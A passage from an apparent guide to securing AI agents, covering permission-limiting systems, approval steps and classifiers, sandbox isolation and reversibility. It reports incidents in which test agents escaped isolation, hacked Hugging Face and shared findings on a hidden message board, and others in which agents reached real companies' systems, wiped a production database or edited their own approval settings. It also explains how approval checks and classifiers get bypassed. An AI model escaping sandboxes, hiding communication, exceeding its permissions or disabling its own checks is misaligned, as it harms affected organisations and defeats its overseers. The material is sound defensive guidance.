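If another email then contains an injected request to forward the inbox to a stranger, the rule-writing model may follow it and propose adding the send tool. The solver will still detect the expansion and hold it for approval. In the tests, only 6% of changes needed approval.

On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On a second test set, ASB, the share fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents completed about as many ordinary tasks as before. In these tests, the software approved every expansion, to imitate a careless user. On AgentDojo, the first set of rules alone reduced successful attacks to 2.5%. That makes sense, because the model wrote those rules before it had read anything untrusted. But the researchers had also allowed all harmless read-only tools by hand, and most of the tests used gpt-4o, now an old model.

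Most of the remaining attacks on ASB used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones. Progent also can't stop an attack that stays within the task's permissions, such as one that makes an agent recommend the attacker's product over equally valid options. And a vague request can produce rules that are too broad. A person should write a fixed rule, such as "never touch production", once. Progent supports this with permanent rules that the task's own rules can't override.

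*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) starts from the permissions that service providers already define. Some permissions include others. For example, permission to manage a calendar includes permission to read it. MiniScope works out this hierarchy, then uses an optimisation program to choose the set of permissions that covers the task with the lowest total weight. No model has to invent a rule, but somebody has to decide how much weight to give each permission.

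*Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) points out that MiniScope's developers don't discuss whether there is only one best set of permissions. Often there may not be. If one permission lets an agent read every message and another lets it delete a single folder, neither includes the other, and which one is "less" depends on what the owner fears. The same paper notes that *When Lower Privileges Suffice* discarded scenarios where the difference in privilege was ambiguous, so real choices will often be harder than the ones in that benchmark.

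*AgenTRIM* (Betser, Bose and colleagues, 2026) controls which tools the model can see. The system audits the tool inventory before the agent runs, then offers the agent only the tools each step needs, which prevents the model from choosing a needlessly powerful one. But once the model can see `issue_refund`, something still has to check the refund amount.

Progent's percentages count successful attacks, so they don't make it the best of the three. MiniScope instead tries to minimise the permissions an agent receives, which also limits the damage from ordinary mistakes. For the shop, a handwritten policy takes less work than any of them and is easier for a reviewer to read. It needs some maintenance, because every new tool needs a rule before it will work, and a mistaken rule will block legitimate refunds until somebody corrects it.

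### Will better models make the limits unnecessary?

There is good evidence that better models need fewer limits. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made needlessly powerful choices in 2.6% of scenarios in the original benchmark, about one twenty-fifth of Qwen3-8B's rate. In Progent's tests without any defence, attacks succeeded 6.8% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4 and 39.9% against gpt-4o. More recent Claude models resisted all 720 injection attempts in the test that Anthropic commissioned. Fixed rules also block sensible exceptions that nobody foresaw, whereas a very good model could apply a rule's purpose to those cases.

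A low error rate can still produce many errors. The shop's agent handles about 73,000 tickets a year. If it broke a rule once in 10,000 tickets, it would break it about seven times a year. If 5,000 shops used the same product, their agents would break the rule about 100 times a day in total. Such errors matter little if the rule concerns the tone of an email, but even one may be too many if the rule protects the customer database, and the shop might see a year of perfect behaviour before it happens.

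These errors may not be independent either, since wording that fools one shop's agent may fool all 5,000. The provider may also replace the model, and the prompt may work less well with the new version, while a cap in the refund function stays the same.

In an October essay, *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (2026), Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, makes the broader argument that models should be treated as companies treat powerful insiders, "not because they are necessarily malicious", but because any capable actor with access to important systems can make mistakes or be compromised. Companies limit what even trusted employees can do and record what they do. By the same reasoning, the controls on a model's access and actions have to be outside the model, and an authorised person should always be able to stop it in the middle of a task.

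Microsoft sells software for managing agents, so Nadella has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but the reasoning is sound regardless. The comparison may even understate the case. A model doesn't risk losing its job when it breaks a rule, as an employee does. Companies also hire people one at a time, while the same model can work in thousands of companies at once.

Better models and limits in code also work well together. Adding Progent's checks to Claude Sonnet 4 reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 6.8% to 0.5%. Better models are most needed for rules that code can't express, such as "don't give customers false hope about a refund". For a limit on an amount, a recipient or a database, writing a few lines of code is easier than waiting for a model that never makes the mistake.

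### Taking the sentence out

The reviewer collects every sentence in the prompt that contains "must", "never", "always", "only" or "do not". Tool descriptions, saved memories and project instruction files can also contain such rules. For each rule, the reviewer looks for code, a credential or the absence of a tool that enforces it, then removes the sentence in a test copy and checks whether the system still blocks the action.

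As in the earlier tests, the reviewer should write the forbidden tool call by hand and submit it through the harness, since the model might decline to make it. For the shop, the results might look like this:

| Rule in the prompt | What enforces it | Result without the sentence | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Never refund more than $100" | Cap in the refund rules | $140 refund refused | None |
| "Only write to the customer on the ticket" | Recipient check in the harness | Email to another test address refused | None |
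| "Never delete a customer's record" | No tool or login that can delete | Call refused | None |
| "Never refund an order after 60 days" | Nothing | Refund on a 90-day-old test order goes through | Add the order date to the refund rules |
| "Never promise a delivery date" | Nothing | Email with an invented date goes out | Insert dates from the order record and check a sample of replies |

The fourth rule is the kind of gap the reviewer is looking for, because adding one more condition fixes it. The fifth can't be made fully reliable, because a model can word a promise of a date in many ways. If the shop accepts that risk, the reviewer should record the rule as guidance so nobody later mistakes it for a control.

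The sentences should go back into the prompt after the test. They reduce the number of refused calls, and the October experiment suggests that they improve the agent's choices among the tools it may use. But the harness should fill in numbers such as the $100 cap from the same setting that the code uses. Otherwise somebody will eventually raise the cap in one place and forget to raise it in the other.

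Two further tests cover conditions that demonstrations leave out. In the first, the reviewer makes a narrow tool return a temporary error and records whether the agent retries it, stops, or uses a more powerful tool. In the second, the reviewer gives the agent a rule in conversation, continues with harmless material until the harness compacts the conversation, and then submits the forbidden call. If the rule existed only in the conversation, the call will go through, even if the summary happened to preserve the rule.

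## Testing whether approval steps stop anything

The shop can't write code that catches every careless promise in an email, so it might have a person approve each reply before the agent sends it. An approval step is easy to build, because the harness only has to pause, show a message and wait for a click. But it leaves the agent's authority in place, so it protects nothing if the approver agrees to everything. The anti-pattern is relying on an approval step without checking that it ever stops anything.

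### How an approval step becomes empty

The most obvious way to bypass approval steps is a blanket approval mode, a setting that lets the agent act without asking. People also create one by accident. Someone tired of requests might allow every command that begins with `python`, which looks like a narrow rule but lets the agent run any Python program it can write. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizeable minority of users inside OpenAI had this rule.

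Approval requests can also arrive too often for anyone to read them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 problem reports and found that automatic approval had contributed to 80 of them. Some users in those cases had accepted the risk because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of requests per session.

In 31 of the reports, the request showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. Someone who approves `python3 setup.py`, for example, approves whatever code that script contains. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most approval requests in commercial products consist of a one-line raw command, the least informative kind of request. A summary written by the agent can be even worse. If it reads "Send apology for late parcel?", the shop's manager won't know that the email also promises delivery by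 Friday.

Some approval steps fail open, meaning they let the action through when the check doesn't finish. For example, a request expires after ten minutes while the manager is at lunch, and the harness proceeds as if the manager had approved it. The harness may also proceed when the checking program crashes. Builders choose this because an overnight job would otherwise stop at the first unanswered request. Delegation Risk Framework recommends treating a timeout as a refusal and halting on an error.

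The approver may also be a second model that misses the same problems as the first. If one model checks an action five times with the same prompt, it is likely to make the same mistake each time.

### How people answer

Users approve 97% of permission requests in Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published that March, reported 93%. Anthropic doesn't say how many users or requests either figure covers. Most of the requests were probably for safe, routine commands, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. But when Claude presented a plan instead of a single command, users rejected 39% of them. They may have read the plans more carefully or disliked the approach.

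People also choose to see fewer approval requests as they gain experience. In a study Anthropic published in February 2026, new users let every action run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. That share rose gradually with experience. The data covered all interactive use by people who signed up after 19 September 2025, according to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), reposted by The Greek Courier. Anthropic attributes the rise partly to growing trust and partly to users changing a default that asked them about every action.

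The approval rate can't show how many harmful requests people catch, so Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. They worked on a coding task without knowing what the study measured, and one permission request in each session showed a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when it appeared early in a session, but only about 5% did after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic was also comparing them with a product it wanted to promote.

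Independent studies also found careless approval, though at different rates. Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers in August and September for *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was 61% among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, so a team's careful code review is little evidence that it approves actions carefully. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve without close review (70%) than those who didn't (43%), even after the researchers adjusted for how much they used agents. The answers were self-reported, and the sample was not representative.

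Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. People who had to decide on all 18 actions approved 40% of those seven. Most let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which was reasonable. Excluding that call, they approved 32%.

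Some products learn from past approvals and stop asking about similar actions. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They warn against treating repeated approval as a stable preference, because the person may just have been tired.

### Letting a classifier approve

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into categories, in this case "allow" and "block". Claude Code's auto mode uses one in place of the user. As Anthropic described it in March, a tool call goes through these steps:

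1. The harness lets read-only tools and edits inside the project folder run without a check. It also respects the user's narrow rules, such as one that allows a code formatter, but ignores rules broad enough to allow any program.
2. Other calls, such as shell commands and web requests, go to the classifier. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' results. The agent therefore can't argue for an action, and a malicious web page can't address the classifier directly.
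3. A quick first stage answers yes or no and blocks when in doubt. A slower second stage reasons about the calls that the first stage flagged.
4. If the classifier blocks a call, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the harness turns to the user, or ends the run if there is no user to ask.

Since August, Anthropic has been making auto mode the default. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), new terminal sessions now start in it on every plan.

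Two independent groups have tested it on requests that leave the limits of the task unclear. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, wrote 128 such requests, for example to clean up old files or cancel jobs. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, used the same requests in November to test newer versions of Claude Code and two other products. Their results for auto mode are far worse than Anthropic's:

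| Test of auto mode | Bad actions missed | Acceptable actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March: 52 real cases of an agent going too far, and 10,000 ordinary calls | 17% | 0.4% |
| Anthropic, August: the dangerous commands shown to the 1,053 testers | 11% | Not stated |
| Ji and colleagues, April: 253 actions on unclear requests | 81% | 32% of those the classifier checked |
| Yang and colleagues, November: 76 actions on unclear requests | 54% | 37% |

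The rates differ mainly because the tests involve different actions, and an obviously dangerous command is easier to catch than the deletion of a file that happens to belong to a colleague. The 17% is also uncertain because it comes from about 9 misses in 52 cases. The true rate for such cases could plausibly be between 9% and 30%.

The argument for auto mode is that, without it, many people click "yes" to nearly everything or bypass permission checks entirely. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with those checks bypassed. In the experiment, the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers refused only 6 that the classifier allowed. Its block rate did not change with session length. OpenAI has a similar feature for its coding agent, Codex. To show how many interruptions this avoids, Trębacz and colleagues give an example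 in which 720 of 10,000 actions would have needed a person's approval. The checking model approved 713 of those and refused 7.

Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reads each request, and advises against using it as a substitute for careful review of important infrastructure. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but treated something the user had said as permission. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history.

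The classifier also can't stop actions it never receives. In the test by Ji and colleagues, 37% of the actions that changed something were edits inside the project folder, which skip the check. When the usual command was unavailable, agents often got the same result by editing a file. OpenAI's testers also misled the company's checking model into approving commands, and Trębacz and colleagues say the model shouldn't be treated as a guarantee of security.

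On balance, auto mode is a clear improvement for people who would otherwise approve everything. It doesn't justify giving an agent a credential it doesn't need.

### When the checker lacks the same rule

A checking model can share the agent's blind spots when both are the same model. In the November test, Qwen Code used Qwen 3.7 Max as both agent and checker. But neither one had been told the rule, and the results suggest that this was the more basic problem.

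In one task, a user asked the agent to delete old experiment files from a range of tickets, without saying whose files. The agent proposed deleting another person's files, and the checker approved. Across the three products, Yang and colleagues recorded 143 actions that went beyond the task. For 132 of them, the rule the action broke appeared in neither the user's request nor any earlier tool output. A person at the keyboard might have known the rule and noticed the violation, if they had read the approval request.

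Better models didn't reliably help. When the researchers resubmitted 84 such actions by Codex to a stronger checking model, it missed 82, while the usual one missed 77. They also gave all 143 actions to nine models using the same procedure, and miss rates ranged from 29% to 87%. A different model may therefore catch more, but it can't reliably infer a rule that nobody has stated.

Adding one sentence to each request, such as one that limited deletions to the user's own files, helped much more. The three products had missed 67–92% of the actions when the researchers resubmitted them with the original requests, but they missed only 8–26% with the added sentence and blocked fewer legitimate actions. When the agents repeated all the tasks with these sentences, none proposed an action outside the limits. However, the researchers took the sentences from the benchmark's answers, and real users will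 leave details out. If a limit is as simple as who owns a file, a policy check in code is more dependable.

Some of the remaining errors came from how Codex combined its judgements of authorisation and risk. In one run, its checker rated 30 actions as poorly authorised but only moderately risky, and approved 16 of them, usually because the damage seemed small or reversible. Other errors came from missing information. A command to cancel a job may contain only the job's number, so a checker that doesn't receive the tool's earlier results can't determine whose job it is.

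The same study shows that failing closed can block many legitimate actions. With Claude Opus 5.5 as its checker, Claude Code missed only 1 of 24 actions instead of 10. But the model had refused all 197 requests that reached the second stage, and Claude Code blocks an action when it gets no verdict. On a separate set of 224 legitimate actions, wrong blocks rose from 23 to 134. Blocking is still the right default when a checker fails, but somebody has to notice the failure quickly, or users will switch the checks off.

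It helps if the harness reports failures separately from refusals. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, Codex does this for timeouts and tells the agent that a timeout doesn't prove the action is unsafe. The action still doesn't run, but the agent has less reason to abandon a sound approach.

### Agents that can change their own limits

An approval step is also useless if the agent can turn it off. Many agents keep their permission settings, instructions and logs in ordinary files, and an agent that can edit files may be able to edit those. Builders rarely intend this, but they give the agent write access to a whole folder because that is easier than listing the files it needs, and the settings are in the same folder. The agent may then change a setting that blocks its work, without any malice, because it mistakes the setting for an error to fix.

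In August 2025, Microsoft fixed a flaw in GitHub Copilot (CVE-2025-53773) that let the coding agent turn off its own approval requests. An attacker could have used the flaw to run commands on a developer's computer.

The remedy is to make an identity the agent cannot use the owner of the settings, instructions and logs. The agent's account can read its settings but not change them, and a separate service writes the log. The agent also needs an ordinary account without administrator rights, because an administrator can take ownership of the files. In its guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate likewise tells builders to prohibit agents from changing their own privileges and to deny them write access to logs.

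This is harder for coding agents, because some of their settings are stored in the project they are supposed to edit. Claude Code partly addresses this by ignoring project settings that would turn on a risky mode. If a project's settings file is set to bypass all permission checks, the session starts in manual mode instead, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*. Anthropic's default classifier rules also block changes to the agent's own permissions, which is a useful second layer but doesn't replace file permissions.

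Separate ownership makes some work slower. If the agent suggests a better instruction for itself, a person has to review it and save it from another account. For a file that changes a few times a month, the delay is minor.

### An invented example: 50 requests instead of 1,000

Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions and one of them is harmful. The number of harmful actions that get through, on average, is:

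`1 - (chance that the person is asked about it × chance that they catch it)`

Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, one of which is harmful. If a person has to approve all of them and catches 20% of harmful actions, an average of 0.8 harmful actions get through. If the harness asks only about the 50 actions that are hard to undo, the harmful one is among them, and the person catches 90%, the average falls to 0.1.

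The result depends mostly on the catch rate rising from 20% to 90%, and the evidence for such a rise is weak. Even the testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session caught it only about 17% of the time. In one part of Yan's experiment, a model screened the 18 actions and asked people about only 10, including all 7 that went too far. People approved 46% of those 7, compared with 40% for people who decided on all 18. If the catch rate stays at 20% in the invented example, 0.8 harmful actions still get through, so the shorter list saves time but doesn't improve safety.

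Fewer requests leave approvers more time for each one. The people who decided on all 18 actions took about eight seconds per decision. At that speed, 1,000 decisions take over two hours. If approvers had only 50 decisions to make in the same time, they could spend 160 seconds on each. That is long enough to open an order or call a colleague, but it helps only if the approver uses the time and the request shows what matters.

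The second assumption is that the harness picks the right 50 actions. If the harmful action is among them only half the time, it gets through 55% of the time even with a 90% catch rate. The harness should therefore choose actions by fixed properties of the tools, such as whether a call deletes data or pays money, and not by the agent's estimate of the risk. The other 950 actions also have to be as easy to undo as the builder thinks. For some of the 50, a delay before a deletion takes effect may work better than asking for approval.

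A classifier with Anthropic's March rates would, on average, let 0.17 harmful actions through and wrongly block about four harmless ones. But those rates come from Anthropic's own employees and a small set of cases. The tests with unclear requests suggest that another company could see much worse results.

### Planting a request that the approver should refuse

The reviewer starts with the log of past approvals, if one exists. According to Wu and colleagues, only 20% of developers log or audit their agents' actions. The log gives the refusal rate and the time per decision. Neither is enough by itself to judge the approval step, because approvers may rightly refuse few requests when nearly all are good and decide quickly when a request is simple.

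The reviewer then compares what the approver saw with the call the harness ran. The request should show the exact recipient, amount or file, taken from the call itself and not from the agent's description. The approval should apply only to that call. In a test copy, the reviewer approves an email, changes its recipient before the harness sends it, and checks that the harness asks for approval again.

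The most informative test is to plant requests that the approver should refuse. The harness marks them as tests and never runs them, even if they are approved. The approver should know that such tests happen, but not when. The reviewer should include both subtle and obvious cases, and place some late in a long shift, because the testers in Anthropic's experiment caught fewer dangerous commands as the number of requests grew. As with the decoy credential, a few tests don't support a firm conclusion.

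Suppose the shop's manager has been approving the agent's replies to customers for a month. The results might look like this:

| Measure | Result | What the shop should change |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate | 4 of 4,000 replies | Nothing yet, because most replies may be fine |
| Typical time per decision | 2 seconds for a 120-word email | Ask about fewer replies |
| What the manager saw | The agent's one-line summary | Show the whole email and highlight any date or promise |
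| Planted requests | 3 of 20 refused | Repeat the test after the other changes |

Two seconds is too short to read 120 words, and the test with planted requests confirms that the approval step stops very little. The shop could set the harness to require approval only for replies that mention a date, a payment or a replacement, and send the rest automatically. Some careless promises will then go out unread, but the manager wasn't catching most of them before.

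If a model does the approving, the reviewer can plant the same requests and also submit legitimate ones to measure how often the model wrongly blocks them. Some of the planted requests should break a rule that the company takes for granted but has never written down. If the model approves those, the first fix is to write the rule down and give it to both the agent and the approving model.

Finally, the reviewer makes the approval step fail in a test copy of the system. They run separate tests in which a request expires, the checking program is stopped, and the program returns an answer other than yes or no. The action should not run in any of these cases. The reviewer then runs a plain script under the agent's account that tries to change the approval settings, the instructions and the log. The operating system should refuse all three changes.

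## Checking what can be undone and what is kept apart

An approval step has to catch a mistake before it happens, but a builder can also give people time to catch it afterwards, for example by making every deletion wait two weeks before it becomes final. Many agents delete, pay and publish without any such delay, and they can often reach tests, production, backups and the open internet from the same environment. These two anti-patterns make each other worse, because an agent with access to both test and production systems can confuse them, and the damage lasts only if nobody can reverse the change.

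Both shortcuts save work. A single environment needs only one set of logins, and a copy of production is the easiest source of realistic test data. A builder who blocks the network soon gets error messages, because installing software usually requires internet access. Most databases also delete data immediately by default.

### Designs that make an action reversible

An action is reversible in practice if somebody can restore the earlier state in time, using means that the agent can't destroy.

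With delayed deletion, the database hides a record when the agent deletes it, and a separate job erases it later, for example after 14 days. The agent's login can hide records, but it can't run that job or shorten the delay. The delay has to be longer than people take to notice a mistake. Under the 48-hour rule Railway adopted after the PocketOS deletion, a volume an agent deletes at 6 p.m. on Friday is gone by 6 p.m. on Sunday, before most offices reopen. A longer delay takes more storage, and if a company has to erase customer data on request, the delay must end before the legal deadline.

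Staged changes take effect a few at a time. Suppose the shop has another agent update 6,000 product prices from a supplier's spreadsheet. The agent writes the new prices to a list, and ordinary code rejects any that differ from the old price by more than half. The code then applies 60 of them and waits for a person to check the results before it applies the rest. If the agent used the wrong exchange rate and every price is 10% too low, the code won't reject them, but only 60 products will have the wrong price when the person checks.

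Versioned data keeps the old value whenever a program writes a new one. Restoring old values can be difficult because people keep working in the meantime. If the shop resets its orders table to two o'clock, it also loses the 40 orders that customers have placed since. To reverse only the agent's changes, the shop needs each version to record the run that made it.

A backup protects against the agent only if the agent's credentials can't delete it, overwrite it or reduce how long the service keeps it. The simplest arrangement is a separate cloud account that copies the data out, with a login that isn't stored anywhere on the agent's machine. The agent shouldn't be able to read the backups either. Steve Jones, writing as way0utwest (2026) in *Smart AI Agents and Data Security*, asks database administrators how likely it is that an agent will find an unprotected backup it can restore, or production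 data in a less secure test system. Either would give the agent real customer data without access to the live database.

Spending and rate limits reduce how much may need to be reversed. The service that carries out the action should enforce them and count everything the agent does. A limit of $10 per session, like the one IBM suggests, stops a single runaway conversation, but an agent that opens 200 sessions a day could still spend $2,000.

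### Actions that nobody can take back

Some effects leave the company's own systems, and no backup can bring them back. The shop could sort its agents' actions like this:

| Action | What the shop can still do an hour later | What to build beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting a record | Restore it completely | A 14-day delay |
| Changing a price | Restore the price, but some customers have already ordered | Staged changes |
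| Refunding a customer | Ask for the money back | A daily limit, and payment at the end of the day |
| Sending an email | Send a correction | A ten-minute hold in the outbox |
| Publishing or disclosing data | Remove the original, but not other people's copies | No tool or network route that can do it |

Holding an email for ten minutes helps only if something checks it during that time. The shop could run code that counts the waiting emails and keeps holding them all if there are far more than usual.

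Removing published material quickly may not be enough. In one of the 2026 incidents in which an AI company's test agent reached real systems, the agent uploaded a harmful software package to a public registry. The registry's security systems removed it after roughly an hour, but by then 15 real systems had downloaded and run it, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). A customer whose medical history has leaked can't replace it the way they could replace a stolen password.

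### A production database mistaken for a scratch one

Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* collects 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage without an attacker, and warns that agents can accidentally harm production systems. Cyera sells data security products, including one called Agent Guardian, so it benefits if companies worry about such accidents. The total also depends on where Cyera looked and what it counted as damage. The cases support the view that such accidents happen regularly but, like OWASP's incident counts, don't give a rate.

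Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"), retells a developer's Reddit post about such an accident in July 2026. The developer had connected Claude Opus 5 directly to a personal website's live database and let it run commands and fix problems by itself. The agent used Prisma, a tool for changing the structure of databases. To plan a change, Prisma needed a scratch database, which it wiped at the start of every run. The agent gave Prisma the address of the live database instead, so Prisma wiped that.

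The reset affected all 22 tables, including users, reviews and nearly 130 entries about software tools. Two tables disappeared because Prisma rebuilt the database from old files that didn't include them. The agent then stopped and reported what it had done. The developer recovered much of the content from backups and other sources, but had to rebuild parts of the site.

Will Madden, who leads the engineering team behind Prisma, blames tools more than agents for accidents like this. In *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (2026), he points out that older versions of Prisma wiped the scratch database without asking, and that only a warning in the documentation protected against entering the wrong address. On-screen warnings don't help much either. When one blocks an automatic run, the error message often names the option that overrides it, and an agent trying to finish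 its job will use that option.

Prisma 8, which Madden was announcing, needs no scratch database and has no command for resetting a real one. Before a change that would destroy data, it lists the exact steps, and consent covers only those steps. A planned change won't run unless the database is at the version the plan started from, which should stop most changes meant for a different database. Builders can set Prisma to reject any deletion that doesn't specify which rows to delete, or to stop a query after 10,000 rows or one second. Madden also announced a service that would try a change on a copy of the database and make a backup before applying it.

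Madden is promoting a product, but the designs are sensible and other tools could copy them. They don't replace separation, because no tool can stop a program that holds the database's keys from connecting directly, as Madden concedes. If the agent had held only the login for a test database, the mistaken address would have caused an error message.

### What a sandbox limits, and three common gaps

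A sandbox has to limit credentials as well as files, programs and network access, and many sandboxes limit only some of these.

A common gap is that the developer mounts their whole home folder in the sandbox so that the agent can find a project. That folder also contains login keys, saved passwords and the settings of other AI tools. The fix is to mount only the project folder, and to make it read-only if the agent doesn't need to edit it.

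Unrestricted outgoing traffic is easy to overlook, because a sandbox may block every incoming connection and still let code send data anywhere. A network rule outside the sandbox should block all outgoing connections except those to a short list of addresses. Some installations and tests will then fail until someone adds the addresses they need.

Inherited environment variables are the third gap. A program normally passes its environment variables to every program it starts, so a harness that keeps the payment key in one of them may pass it to each command the agent runs. The harness should start those commands with an empty environment and add only the variables they need.

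Builders usually choose between three kinds of isolation:

- **A separate user account** on the same machine is the cheapest. The operating system stops the agent from opening other users' private files or changing settings it doesn't own. But the account can usually contact any network address and read files that are open to everyone on the machine.
- **A container** gives the agent its own view of files and programs and starts within seconds. It shares the kernel, the core of the operating system, with the host machine, so a flaw in the kernel can let code out. So can a careless setting, such as one that gives the container administrator rights over the host.
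- **A virtual machine** runs its own kernel on simulated hardware, so code has to break through a much smaller boundary to reach the host. It takes more memory and usually starts more slowly. It is the best of the three for code that nobody has read.

None of them restricts the network enough by default, and none helps if the builder puts a production password inside. A coding agent that installs unfamiliar packages is worth running in a virtual machine. For the shop's support agent, which no longer has a shell, a container that can reach only a short list of addresses is probably enough.

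### OpenAI's test agents and Hugging Face

During an internal test of their hacking skills in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the test's answers. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it "a significant security incident", as Fatimah (2026) reported in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*.

The test ran in what OpenAI (2026) described as a "highly isolated environment". The sandboxes had no direct internet access, but they could install software packages through one internal service that fetched the packages from the internet. The service could therefore contact the internet and store files where agents in other sandboxes would find them, both of which the sandboxes were supposed to prevent. The agents exploited previously unknown flaws in the service to get online, and they used it as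 a message board to share what they had found.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team saw an agent using the message board in late May, along with some forbidden internet access. When the service went down in early July, the people leading the response didn't know about the board or understand its significance. They rebuilt the service, which wiped the board, but by 8 July the agents had a new one and internet access again. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to the cause.

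OpenAI has since removed the package service from the research cluster involved and now requires risky model-written code to run in virtual machines. Two independent sets of network rules apply to those machines, one at the sandbox and one at the cluster, so a flaw in one set should no longer be enough to bypass the network restrictions. OpenAI also monitors the written reasoning of its most capable models in all training and testing that involves tools.

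The conditions were unusual because the models ran with reduced safeguards, their task was to attack software, and no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 problems. Those 198 made up 93% of the problems the agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI later found that the models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold with the harness and prompt it uses for customers, so a shop's support agent is very unlikely to behave like this. But the flaw in the network design is common, and a reviewer should assume the agent can reach every service the sandbox can contact.

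### The Claude and Gemini cases

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic found six in which Claude models had gained access to the real systems of three organisations. The models didn't have to break out of the test environment. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner Irregular had left the environment connected to the internet, although the prompt told the models they had no access. In one test, the fictional target had the same name as a real website. Anthropic could initially reach only two of the organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

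Google's Gemini models accessed three companies' systems in May during tests that Irregular ran. According to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026), Irregular had accidentally given a fictional company a name that matched a real internet domain, and internet access was unintentionally available. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that the AI companies and Irregular hadn't fully agreed on test procedures and safeguards (Sabin, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, 2026). Irregular says it has fixed the known problems.

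The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately allowed internet access during testing. Claude Mythos 5 went beyond its permitted task in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute counted 19 such actions in total, including those by OpenAI's agents (Abdullahi, *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions*, 2026). AISI no longer allows internet access by default.

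The companies differ on how far the models were at fault. Google says its models stopped once they recognised real companies, and it doesn't regard the cases as misalignment. One of Anthropic's models stopped after it concluded that its target was real, but an older one continued despite recognising that it had reached a real system. In July, Anthropic called its cases closer to an operational failure than a failure of the model. A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it also blamed the models' willingness to do harm for a narrow goal and their tendency to explain away evidence that the systems were real. A reviewer doesn't have to settle this, because a test environment has to prevent models from doing harm "regardless of whether they behave as expected" (AISI, 2026).

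Anthropic concluded that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. Its new rules for tests of hacking skills, which it also asks outside testers to follow, block the internet by default and keep the keys for the model outside the sandbox. Somebody has to verify this before every test. The testers should also have the model look for ways out, under close supervision, and check that the task can be solved. A monitor watches each run and ends it if the model goes beyond its limits.

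Anthropic also wants prompts to state limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of as facts, such as "You do not have internet access". If a configuration error makes the stated fact false, an agent that believes it may continue when it should stop. Claude had been told it was offline, so it mistook the real systems it found for part of the exercise. A prompt that tells an agent it is working on a test database carries the same risk.

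### Restoring, reaching out and stopping

The reviewer first restores a backup into an empty, isolated database, using a login the agent doesn't have. They record how long the restore takes, how many records are missing and how old the newest backup is. Restoring last night's backup can lose up to a day's orders. PocketOS at first had only a three-month-old copy. The reviewer then runs a plain script under the agent's account that tries to read, overwrite and delete a dummy backup and to shorten its retention period. All four attempts should fail.

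Next, the reviewer runs a script inside the agent's environment that tries to connect to the production database, the backup store and an outside address the reviewer controls. All of these connections should fail. If the production database prompts for a password instead, it is protected only until the agent finds one. The reviewer then tries the same connections through every service the sandbox is allowed to use, and checks whether one sandbox can read a file written in another. Any new network rule can change these results, so the script should run automatically whenever the rules change.

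To time a shutdown, the reviewer has the agent's harness perform a harmless action, such as adding a line to a file, every second in a test copy, then asks whoever is on duty to stop the agent. The shutdown time is measured from that request until the last line appears. Sub-agents, queued jobs and automatic restarts may continue after the main agent has stopped, and an access token may keep working until somebody revokes it. The test is worth running on a weekend, when the only person who knows how to stop the agent may be away.

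Shutting everything down can take days. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company began stopping the tests shortly after the alert on 19 July. It reported the related models shut down by 23 July, then found another version still in use and shut that down on 29 July. OpenAI is now building software that can halt all tests of a given kind at once.

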